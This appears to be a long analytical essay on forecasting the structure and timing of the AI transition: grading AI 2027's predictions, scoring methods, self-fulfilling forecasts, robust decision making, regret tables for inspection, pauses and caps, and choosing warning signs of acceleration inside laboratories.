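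The contrast is probably overstated. The survey asked for full ranges only in the rapid scenario and overall, so Karger and colleagues had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. The calculation therefore treats two economists who disagree about whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreeing about its effects. Economists' views of AI vary most on that question, with the middle half giving the slow scenario probabilities from 17 to 60 per cent.

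A cruder check treats the three scenarios separately. With growth in each scenario held at the median, an economist at the pessimistic quartile for AI progress (60 per cent slow, 7 per cent rapid) would forecast 2.3 per cent growth overall, and one at the optimistic quartile (17 per cent slow, 20 per cent rapid) would forecast 2.6 per cent. With the probabilities held at their averages, moving from the lower to the upper quartile for growth in every scenario raises the forecast from 2.0 to 2.9 per cent. Disagreement about growth within each scenario still matters more than disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities, but by a factor of about two and a half.

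So economists seem to differ mainly about effects. The result is weaker evidence about the dispute between economists and people who expect superintelligence, because the "rapid" category has no upper limit. One respondent might picture AI that just qualifies, and another something far more capable. Their different growth forecasts would then reflect a disagreement about AI's capabilities. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it had a limited effect, because most written explanations described similar abilities.

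### Choosing early questions

Many structural forecasts concern events decades away. FRI's conditional trees connect such an event to questions that will be answered much sooner. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a tree in *Conditional Trees* (2024) as a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram of questions in which the answer to one changes the probabilities of the others. According to *Conditional Trees* (2024) by the forecasting website Metaculus, FRI tested the method between May 2022 and October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. The final question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus then opened that question and the four early questions that the study had found most informative to the public.

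A good early question has an uncertain answer that would change the later probability a great deal. Suppose a forecaster gives self-sustaining acceleration a 20 per cent chance of occurring within ten years of the day AI first does half of a laboratory's research. The forecaster considers three early events, all with invented probabilities:

| Early event, within two years of that day | Chance it happens | Later probability if it does | Later probability if it doesn't | Average change |
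|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory holds its computing power fixed for a year and its progress still speeds up | 10% | 60% | 15.6% | 8 points |
| A model beats the top benchmark score by a year's progress | 50% | 25% | 15% | 5 points |
| An AI system designs a chip factory without human help | 1% | 90% | 19.3% | 1.4 points |

The last column multiplies each possible change in the later probability by its chance of happening and adds the results. For the first event, it adds 10 per cent of a 40-point rise to 90 per cent of a 4.4-point fall, counting both changes as positive. The chip factory would be the most dramatic news of the three, but it's so unlikely that the forecaster will probably learn almost nothing by asking about it. As in cross-impact analysis, the average of the two later probabilities, weighted by their chances, must equal the original 20 per cent.

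The forecaster extends the tree by assuming one answer to the best question and looking for the next question that would matter most in that case. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a related proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write a cluster of early questions for each scenario, so that the answers show which scenario is emerging.

The same question can be informative for one person and useless to another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people can expect identical benchmark scores and still disagree about how close those scores bring us to human-level AI. It calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. Two such people could forecast every benchmark correctly for years without getting closer to agreement, so they need a question on which their later probabilities would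 move apart. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing someone else's tree and filling in one's own probabilities, because it's easier to correct a flawed model than to build one from nothing.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

*AI 2027* made numerical predictions for particular months. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues concluded that progress on the quantitative predictions was roughly 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

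A pace of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. If a scenario has a company reach some level of sales after 12 months and it really takes 16, the pace is 12/16, or 0.75. The individual results varied a lot:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
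| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65 per cent figure depends on the averaging method. AI Futures Project first averaged the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then combined the categories, which gave 58 to 66 per cent. An equally simple method, giving each of the 15 predictions equal weight, would have produced a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The team had a fair reason for preferring the lower figure, since seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less central to AI progress.

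### What a slow clock leaves intact

If every part of a scenario runs at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, each interval becomes about 1.5 times as long and the events still happen in the same order. The takeoff in *AI 2027* lasts about a year, so at this pace it would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. AI Futures Project also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, and with that adjustment its model put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Most of the structural forecast would still be correct, though the dates would be wrong.

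But the parts of a transition can run at different speeds, which may change the order of events. Suppose a scenario has AI double the speed of research in month 18 and a company reach $100 billion in revenue in month 20. If research runs at 60 per cent of the predicted pace and revenue at 110 per cent, research speed doubles in month 30 and the company reaches its revenue in month 18. The average pace of 85 per cent would look respectable, but the forecast of what comes first would be wrong. The spread of the pace figures therefore matters at least as much as their average in checking a structural forecast.

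A scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 misjudged the spacing between events in this way. In it, the United States restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024, and AI beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, both happened in late 2022, so events that the scenario placed at least half a year apart happened almost together. The wave of AI propaganda that Kokotajlo also predicted did not happen. The article still praises the forecast very highly, and its writer, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

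In August 2026, the AI Futures team raised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The rise may reflect changes to the list of predictions rather than faster AI progress. The team removed the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 figures for computing power, and split one estimate of research speed into two. It had good reasons to drop items whose dates had passed, but one of them, the SWE-bench result, was among the scenario's clearest misses. The team could have shown how much of the rise was real by also publishing an updated grade on the old list.

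In the same update, the team judged the scenario's section on early 2026, about the automation of programming, to be very accurate and its section on mid-2026 to be "more of a miss". In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, but it had apparently not done so. The team also thought the leading American companies were less secure than it had predicted.

### Marking one's own work

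The graders deserve credit for publishing their calculations and several embarrassing results, including an error in a graph they had released with *AI 2027*. METR's 80 per cent time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the model the graph was supposed to be based on. The same data can therefore be read as "well behind" or "on pace", and the graders had to decide how much their own mistake should count.

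The graders faced a similar choice about how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project says the scenario started from too high an estimate because METR had not yet published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down. Suppose the scenario has AI making research 1.3 times as fast at the start and 1.5 times as fast a year later, while the true figures are 1.1 and 1.3. The speed-up grew by the predicted amount, but after a year it has only reached the scenario's starting point, so the pace is calculated as zero. In another reply, on the blog Second Thoughts, a grader says the very low grade for research speed comes more from a changed view of this starting level than from slow growth. The grader adds that the 80 per cent grade for company finances is an average of revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, and valuation, which was behind it.

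Self-grading is more of a problem with the qualitative predictions. AI Futures Project marked "AIs function more like employees" as fairly accurate, but a sceptic could reasonably have marked it wrong. A prediction that companies would have written rules for their models' behaviour was already true at publication, as the graders admit. They also wrote that the race between companies was closer than they had predicted. That miss matters a great deal because the story depends on one company's lead, but a general verdict of "most on pace" gives it no special weight. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* added that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned, meaning it has the goals its developers intended, until something goes wrong.

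Even a better-worded forecast can be hard to judge. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisits his prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, he at first thought the prediction was plainly refuted, but on closer inspection he found the case more ambiguous.

Naam, an outside critic, uses a different measure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing *AI 2027* with OpenAI's records of real research tasks. He finds that the length of task AI can complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implies. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks with answers that a computer can check, so he may well be right that they make the scenario look more accurate than it is. However, the comparison covers only four months at one company, and *AI 2027*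 is mostly about what happens after AI can do such work.

The grades so far are weak evidence about that later part. Someone who thinks AI research will hit a bottleneck in 2028 could have predicted nearly everything *AI 2027* got right about 2025, including unreliable agents and rising revenue. A correct prediction supports one theory over another only if it was less likely under the other theory. The AI Futures Project itself expects that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to say with confidence whether a takeoff will begin in 2027.

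### Conditions that never occur

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If economists are right to give rapid progress a 14 per cent chance, there is an 86 per cent chance that their forecasts for that scenario can never be scored. Forecasters therefore have little to lose by being careless about unlikely scenarios, although those are often the ones that matter most to governments.

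Researchers can still check their answers for consistency. If a forecaster gives rapid progress a 14 per cent chance and is certain that growth would then exceed 5 per cent, the overall chance of growth above 5 per cent must be at least 14 per cent. Karger and colleagues fitted curves to the economists' ranges and found that 11 to 21 per cent of them, depending on the question, were inconsistent in a similar way. Some of these inconsistencies may come from the curves rather than the economists' beliefs.

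### One transition, few independent tests

Forecasters normally show that their probabilities are reliable by making many forecasts and checking, for example, that about a fifth of the events they gave a 20 per cent chance happened. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, and there will probably be only one transition to score.

One result is little evidence of whether the economists or the superforecasters are better at forecasting. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for the scenario that occurred and 0 for the others, so lower is better. If progress by 2030 turns out to be moderate, the economists' average probabilities will score 0.45 and the superforecasters' 0.55. If it turns out to be slow, the economists' will score 0.62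 and the superforecasters' 0.50.

Splitting a scenario into many small predictions helps less than it seems to, because the predictions tend to succeed or fail together. Under a standard formula, n related predictions count as n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent ones, where ρ (rho) is their average correlation. With a correlation of 0.5 (an invented value), the 15 predictions in the first grading of *AI 2027* would count as about two independent ones.

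### Forecasts that change the outcome

People may act on a forecast and so make it false. Suppose a serious AI accident has a 40 per cent chance if nobody takes precautions, and people's precautions cut that chance by half a percentage point for each point in a widely believed forecast. Publishing a forecast of 40 per cent would then lower the true chance to 20 per cent. Only a forecast of about 27 per cent would stay correct after people acted on it, because 40 − (0.5 × 27) is roughly 27.

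A forecast can also help to bring about what it predicts. Suppose laboratories have a 20 per cent chance of starting a reckless race if no forecast is published, and each percentage point in a published forecast raises that chance by half a point because it frightens them. The only forecast that would match the resulting risk is 40 per cent. A forecaster who published that figure would look well calibrated but would have helped to double the risk.

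Kokotajlo and colleagues said they aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, but also hoped to start a conversation about how to steer towards good futures. If they succeed in the second aim, the scenario's racing ending becomes less likely. A peaceful 2030 therefore wouldn't show on its own whether they had misunderstood AI or people had acted on their warning.

One remedy is to publish two forecasts, one that assumes nobody reacts and one that includes the likely reaction. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* provides the first kind. Its forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, whereas earlier ones were unclear about whether they allowed for government intervention. This makes the forecasts easier to interpret but adds a condition that may never be met. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that laboratories or governments may yet act together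 to limit the pace. If they do, anyone checking the forecasts will have to judge how much of any delay those limits caused.

### Rewriting the forecast afterwards

In November 2025 the *AI 2027* team added a note to its website explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI, and that its median dates had been somewhat later. The note corrects a misunderstanding, but it also makes a late arrival look less like a forecasting error, so a scorer should keep a copy of the page as first published and score that version.

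Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they learn more. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 because progress had been faster than he expected. But someone who publishes a new forecast every few months can later point to whichever version did best. A fair scorer would grade every dated version and weight each by how long it stood.

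### A scoring sheet

A single grade combines errors with very different consequences, so the sheet below separately grades four parts of an invented forecast about three milestones. In milestone A, AI does half of a laboratory's research. In B, the laboratory's rate of progress has doubled. In C, AI does all of the laboratory's research.

| Part | Written down beforehand | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
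| Order | A, then B, then C | A, then B, then C | Right |
| Spacing | The second gap is half as long as the first (12 months, then 6) | 20 months, then 10 | Right |
| Mechanism | AI labour causes the speed-up, so laboratories that don't automate fall behind | Laboratories that didn't automate sped up just as much, because all of them bought more chips | Wrong |
| Pace | 18 months from A to C | 30 months | 0.6 |

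This forecaster was right about the order and rhythm of events but wrong about what caused them. The error in pace matters less, because stretching the dates would correct it. The error about the cause would seriously mislead a government that relied on the forecast, which might regulate automated research when limits on chips would have done more.

The sheet also needs marks for "open", when the deadline has not passed, and "void", when a forecast's condition was never met. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which scores another well-known AI scenario, leaves open the claim that AI will do an AI researcher's work by 2027 and marks an intelligence explosion in 2027–29 as pending, so neither counts as a hit or a miss. Someone other than the forecaster should fill in the sheet, ideally someone who has also scored a rival forecast on the same questions.

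On such a sheet, *AI 2027* would so far get good marks for order, apart from the missing merger of Chinese projects. Its marks for spacing would be mixed, because revenue came early, the valuation came late and the leading companies stayed closer together than in the story. Its pace would be 0.65 for 2025 and between 0.7 and 0.9 by August 2026. Its mark for mechanism would still be undecided. The scenario has AI making research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and the graders say they wish they had better estimates of that number.

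## Choosing policies and warning signs when the structure is unknown

Governments have to make many decisions before anyone can tell which kind of AI transition is under way. They can test whether a decision depends on the date of the transition or on its structure by changing one at a time and checking whether the best choice changes. The first comparison moves the date by ten years and keeps the structure fixed. The second keeps the date fixed and replaces a gradual transition with one that accelerates inside laboratories.

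A university deciding whether to open a five-year course for court translators mainly needs to know when the AI transition will come, because machines may be doing the work before its first students graduate. A regulator deciding where to test AI models mainly needs to know how the transition will unfold. If progress is gradual and companies release models promptly, tests at release will catch most problems. If progress accelerates inside laboratories, the most dangerous systems may exist for months before any release, so inspectors should work in the laboratories. A ten-year change in the date would affect when inspectors start, but not where they should work. A hospital deciding whether to keep offline copies of its patient records needs neither forecast, because criminals already attack hospital computer systems.

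Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments start with decisions like the hospital's, such as building technical expertise and the capacity to evaluate AI systems, tracking capabilities, and setting up forums for international coordination. They also warn against the common argument that preparing too much always does less harm than preparing too little, because it can be used to justify almost any spending. Badly designed rules can favour large companies and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result.

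### Planning for a wide range of dates

Toby Ord recommends planning for all the credible dates at once when a decision depends on when transformative AI arrives. His own median, given in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, is 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years away. Even Kokotajlo, whom many people associate with 2027, has a wide distribution. Ord reads it as giving a 28 per cent chance that such AI arrives in the current American presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after and 24 per cent later. Under that distribution, a plan made only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three.

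Ord wants governments to hedge more against early arrival, when they would be least prepared. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk focus too much on early arrival and neglect projects that take five years or more to produce results. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps roughly 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have.

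That calculation treats everything after the arrival date as too late, which is truer of some structures than others. If the transition begins in year four and lasts six years, a book that takes effect in year five can still influence most of it, but the book comes too late if the transition lasts six months. Someone choosing a long project therefore needs to consider a range of structures as well as a range of dates.

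### Finding where a policy fails

Researchers at RAND developed a method called robust decision making for choices of this kind. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes argued that when experts can't agree on a model or on probabilities, planners should look for a policy that does reasonably well across many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. A computer runs each policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. Analysts then look for the conditions in which a policy does badly, change the policy to cope with them, and run it again.

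Lempert and David Groves later applied the method to a Southern California water agency's plans. The agency's existing plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. Managers could then watch for these conditions without having to agree on the chance of a drought.

A common way to compare policies across futures is by regret, the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best policy would have achieved there. The table gives three policies invented scores out of 100 in each of three structures.

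| Policy | Gradual | Accelerating inside laboratories | Stalled | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait: test models only at release | 80 (regret 0) | 10 (regret 70) | 90 (regret 0) | 70 |
| Inspect: put auditors inside laboratories | 75 (regret 5) | 60 (regret 20) | 75 (regret 15) | 20 |
| Cap: limit the size of training runs now | 65 (regret 15) | 80 (regret 0) | 40 (regret 50) | 50 |

Waiting does badly if progress accelerates unobserved, while a cap does badly if progress has stalled, because the cap then prevents little harm and blocks the large experiments that might revive useful progress. Inspection is not the best policy in any of these cases, but it has the lowest worst-case regret, so a cautious government would choose it.

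The choice can change when evidence rules out one of the structures:

| Structure ruled out | Largest regret: wait | Largest regret: inspect | Largest regret: cap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 20 | 50 | Inspect |
| Gradual | 70 | 20 | 50 | Inspect |
| Accelerating | 0 | 15 | 50 | Wait |
| Stalled | 70 | 20 | 15 | Cap |

Research that could rule out a gradual transition would therefore not help with this decision, but research on acceleration could make inspection unnecessary.

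Minimising the largest regret ignores probabilities, so a very unlikely structure can determine which policy is chosen. A government willing to use rough probabilities can check for this. If gradual and stalled progress are equally likely, waiting has the highest average payoff when the chance of acceleration is below about 17 per cent, inspection when it is between about 17 and 53 per cent, and a cap when it is higher. Two officials who put the chance at 20 and 50 per cent can therefore agree on inspection without settling their disagreement about the probability.

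The next step in robust decision making is to look for conditions in which the chosen policy would fail. Suppose the policy is inspection, with auditors reporting every three months and the government needing another three months to act. It fails if a laboratory can go from automated research to a dangerous system in less than six months. Monthly reports, and emergency powers that take effect within two weeks, would cut the delay to about six weeks. The policy would still fail if a laboratory moved faster than that, but in far fewer possible futures.

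### Deciding in advance when to change course

Planners can also choose a sequence of policies. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel, Warren Walker and Judith ter Maat, describes a method for doing this and tests it on water management in the Netherlands. For each policy, planners identify the condition under which it stops meeting its goal. A dyke built for half a metre of sea-level rise stops being adequate beyond that level, whether the sea reaches it in 2050 or 2090. Planners then choose the next policy and set a trigger that leaves enough time to put it in place before the current one fails.

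This suits a structural forecast well, because planners can state the trigger without a date. But the right trigger depends on how fast progress is accelerating. Suppose inspection stops working once a laboratory progresses at ten times today's rate, and the next policy takes a year to put in place. If the rate of progress doubles every six months, the government must start on that policy when the rate reaches 2.5 times today's. If it doubles every three months, the trigger would have to be about 0.6 times today's rate, which is slower than current progress. By the time anyone noticed an acceleration that fast, it would be too late to start preparing the next policy, so the slow parts, such as passing a law, have to be done beforehand.

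Sarma and colleagues also recommend explicit triggers for revising assumptions about long timelines. Planners would revise them if AI completes on its own software projects that last several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second trigger needs a definition of "substantially", because by Anthropic's own figures the company is well past half if collaboration counts, but well short of it if only work that Claude leads counts.

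In the same RAND review, Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks, but no single milestone of this kind changed policy dramatically. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They prefer to use indicators in regular assessments.

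Their caution makes sense for expensive responses that are hard to reverse. But a trigger that leads only to another meeting is easy to ignore, especially when companies and ministers would rather carry on. A reasonable compromise is to make cheap, reversible steps automatic, such as switching from quarterly to monthly reports, and to require a vote within a fixed number of days on more drastic steps, such as a cap.

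Some responses also must be prepared long before they are triggered. Sarma and colleagues think support for displaced workers can wait for evidence of displacement, but passing the necessary laws and building the retraining programmes takes years.

### Keeping several strategies available

RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (Chessen, 2026) proposed a broader version of this approach in September 2026. Chessen describes seven possible American strategies for superintelligence, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration. He argues that each relies on unsettled assumptions, and that committing too early or too late closes off options. He therefore recommends that the United States build up its ability to choose later.

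Five uncertainties decide which of the seven strategies makes sense, according to a summary by Clark, in *Import AI 473*:

- how close AI is to being so dangerous that the risks outweigh the benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably
- whether countries can cooperate to restrain development
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether a government can suppress AI programmes at home or abroad

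Whether a lead would be decisive depends heavily on the structure of the transition, since a small lead matters much more if AI research speeds itself up. The feasibility of suppression also depends on that structure, because controls on chips would do much less to stop an acceleration that runs on better software and the chips a country already has.

The report's near-term recommendations include research on AI safety, better knowledge of the most advanced systems at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, and plans for a crisis. Most of these would be useful under several of the seven strategies. But some strategies conflict, so a government that tries to keep all seven open may unintentionally commit itself to one. For example, to keep dominance possible, the United States has to stay well ahead of China, and a visible effort to do so makes it harder to build the trust that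 joint development would need.

Other RAND work has similar aims. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) seeks to keep the United States from strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without restricting the pace of progress. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) makes the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover the central goal of policy, because experts disagree so strongly about speed. Resilience is a good answer to cyberattacks or job losses, which a society can survive and learn from, but a much weaker one to a permanent loss of control, after which there may be no recovery.

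In *Import AI 468*, Clark summarises a more specific list from the think tank IFP of 23 "low-regret" ideas for dealing with automated AI research. Its seven categories include transparency about automated research, verification technology and a longer American lead. Transparency probably deserves the label "low-regret", since it helps a government tell the structures apart and has relatively small downsides if progress stalls. Extending the lead is more doubtful, since it could allow more time to deal with an acceleration or could prompt a rival to race harder.

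### What can wait for better AI

If AI will soon be much better than people at solving problems, a government could leave some problems to it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reply to a stronger version of this view, that only AI alignment needs attention now. The argument is that if superintelligence is misaligned, nothing else will matter, and if it is aligned, it will solve the remaining problems.

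They agree that some work can wait. Searching for drug candidates by hand has limited value if AI will soon search far faster, because the early effort only helps in the years before that AI arrives. They also expect nanotechnology to come late in the transition, so they think a few specialists are enough for now.

Other problems arise before AI can solve them. A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country, and would then also control the superintelligence that might have restored the balance of power. AI may also disrupt public debate before it is good enough to help manage the disruption.

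Some problems arrive late but are easiest to address early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives these examples:

| Why the opportunity closes | Example |
|---|---|
| Early rules last | Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and expect major agreements on outer space around 2027; the last significant space treaty has lasted nearly 60 years |
| People and institutions are slow | Treaties take years to negotiate, and whoever is in office when superintelligence arrives may be hard to replace |
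| Nobody yet knows who will win | The United States and China could each promise to share the gains if they reach superintelligence first |

The last opportunity for a deal to share power may pass well before superintelligence exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that a country would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. A country that thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning would want a much larger guaranteed share. If progress accelerates inside laboratories, the leader may learn of its advantage before anyone else does and lose interest in a deal while its rival still wants one.

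Governments can also start benefiting from AI sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that civil servants who work on sensitive subjects in Britain and the United States can't easily use the best publicly available models. Approving secure versions takes time, and in a fast transition a delay of a few months could mean that officials get help only after the main decisions have been made. Faster approval would still make the civil service more efficient in a gradual or stalled transition, so this is one of the paper's safer recommendations.

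### What an extra year or two would buy

The slowdown that Amodei called for in September 2026 is meant to gain an extra year or two. How much that time is worth depends on the structure. Suppose society needs three years to develop safeguards after AI first does half of a laboratory's research. Without a slowdown, dangerous systems arrive six years after that point if progress is gradual, and one year after it if progress accelerates. These figures are invented:

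| Policy, starting at that point | Gradual: years until dangerous systems | Accelerating: years until dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 6 | 1 |
| Two-year pause | 8 | 3 |
| Half speed throughout | 12 | 2 |

If progress is gradual, the safeguards are ready in time anyway, so the pause mostly delays the benefits of AI. If progress accelerates, there is only a third of the time needed to prepare the safeguards without the pause, and all of it with the pause. Halving the speed of progress adds six years in the gradual case, when the extra time isn't needed, but only one year in the accelerating case.

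The table assumes that progress stops completely during the pause. If companies only stopped training large models, they could keep buying chips and collecting research ideas. At the growth rates estimated by Genewein and colleagues, effective computing power grows about 11-fold a year, so the first model trained after a two-year pause could use more than a hundred times as much as the last one trained before it. In the gradual case, companies might then catch up completely, and dangerous systems would arrive on the original date after a sudden jump. Catching up would be harder in the accelerating case, because much of the research there depends on steadily better AI, which a real pause would prevent.

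*Pacing the Frontier*, a paper Clark summarises, distinguishes chips and researchers' time from algorithms and trained models. The first two are rival goods, because one company's use of them leaves less for others, and governments can monitor, tax or redirect them. Algorithms and trained models are much harder to control because anyone can easily copy them. A slowdown that relies on restricting chips will therefore work best if progress depends on more chips, and worst if progress comes from software that improves itself.

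The paper also collects objections to slowing down. Patients would wait longer for new treatments, and power could become more concentrated. People might feel safer than they are. A later slowdown could be better targeted, because AI could help design it. Bad restrictions are also hard to remove, as with nuclear power. The case for waiting until AI can help is reasonable if progress is gradual, but if progress accelerates, AI might be both capable enough to help and safe enough to trust for only a matter of weeks.

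Some governments and companies reject a slowdown altogether. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed in September 2026 never to "stifle" AI. In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay one of its own models. Delays by individual companies may be enough if danger comes mainly from released products, but delaying a launch does little if the danger comes from acceleration inside laboratories, because the company can go on using the model for research. Clark's company, Anthropic, has called for a slowdown. Clark's summary adds that chip and cloud companies have the most to lose from one, so voluntary action may not be enough.

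Rivals may also refuse because they expect to be cheated. *Racing to Ruin*, a game-theory paper that Clark describes, models two companies whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. With little trust, the companies race until the disaster happens. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race until the disaster. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

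More transparency doesn't always help in this model. Once a company can quickly check whether its rival has stopped, it has more reason to wait for the rival to stop first. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that shared risks could create conditions for rivals to cooperate.

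How the transition unfolds determines how quickly cheating on a pause must be detected. If it takes three months to confirm that a rival has stopped, a cheater gains three months of progress at today's pace. If progress is ten times faster, the cheater gains what would take two and a half years at today's rate, which may be enough to win outright. The countries or companies that would benefit most from a pause would then also have the most reason to fear one. This is a good argument for building the means of verification before progress accelerates.

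### Choosing signposts

A good signpost appears early enough to act on, is hard to fake, would be unlikely in any other scenario, and comes with a named action. These three signs meet the criteria to very different degrees:

| Sign | Visible early? | Hard to game? | Tied to one structure? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model beats the best public benchmark score by half a year's progress | Only if the company releases it promptly | No, because the test set-up can change the score | No, because a withheld model can produce a jump without any acceleration | Repeat the test independently |
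| The largest cloud companies cut spending on AI chips for two quarters in a row | Within months, from company accounts | Fairly | Loosely tied to stalling, but a financial crisis could also cause it | Review whether inspection is still worth its cost |
| Progress speeds up for two quarters in a laboratory whose computing power and staff stay fixed | Yes, but only to people inside | Only if auditors check the records | Strongly tied to acceleration inside laboratories | Vote on a cap within 30 days |

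The benchmark gets the most press coverage, but it would not affect the choice in the regret table. Suppose a government puts the chance of acceleration at 30 per cent, and thinks a benchmark jump has a 50 per cent chance of occurring if progress is accelerating and a 40 per cent chance if it isn't. A jump would raise the government's estimate to 35 per cent and the absence of one would lower it to 26 per cent, but inspection would remain the best policy in both cases.

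Suppose the laboratory sign has a 70 per cent chance of appearing if progress is accelerating and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. Seeing it would raise the estimated probability of acceleration to 75 per cent and make a cap the best policy. Not seeing it would lower the estimate to about 13 per cent and make waiting the best policy. A government that imposed the cap after seeing the sign would still have a one-in-four chance of responding to a false alarm, so it should be able to lift the cap quickly.

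This information is hard to get. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and think laboratories are best placed to track it. But a company that reports an acceleration invites regulation and alerts its competitors, so no company wants to publish first. Sarma and colleagues suggest common reporting standards, set through voluntary commitments or government-arranged agreements, that would cover computing power and staff numbers as well as the share of research that is automated.

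Laboratories also seldom hold their computing power and staff fixed, so auditors would usually have to estimate how much of any speed-up came from extra chips or people. That would make the sign less reliable than in the example. A government could make it more reliable by requiring each large laboratory to keep one research team on a fixed budget of chips and staff, with access to the latest models. If that team's results came faster each quarter, the most likely cause would be better AI.

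*Pacing the Frontier* recommends settling further questions before a trigger is reached, including who watches for the sign, who decides that it has appeared and how much error to accept in order to act quickly. It recommends settling the same questions about ending an intervention. Once a cap is in force, a lack of acceleration no longer shows that the cap is unnecessary, because the cap may be preventing it. Lifting the cap therefore requires a different sign, such as safeguards that have passed independent tests on the most capable existing models.
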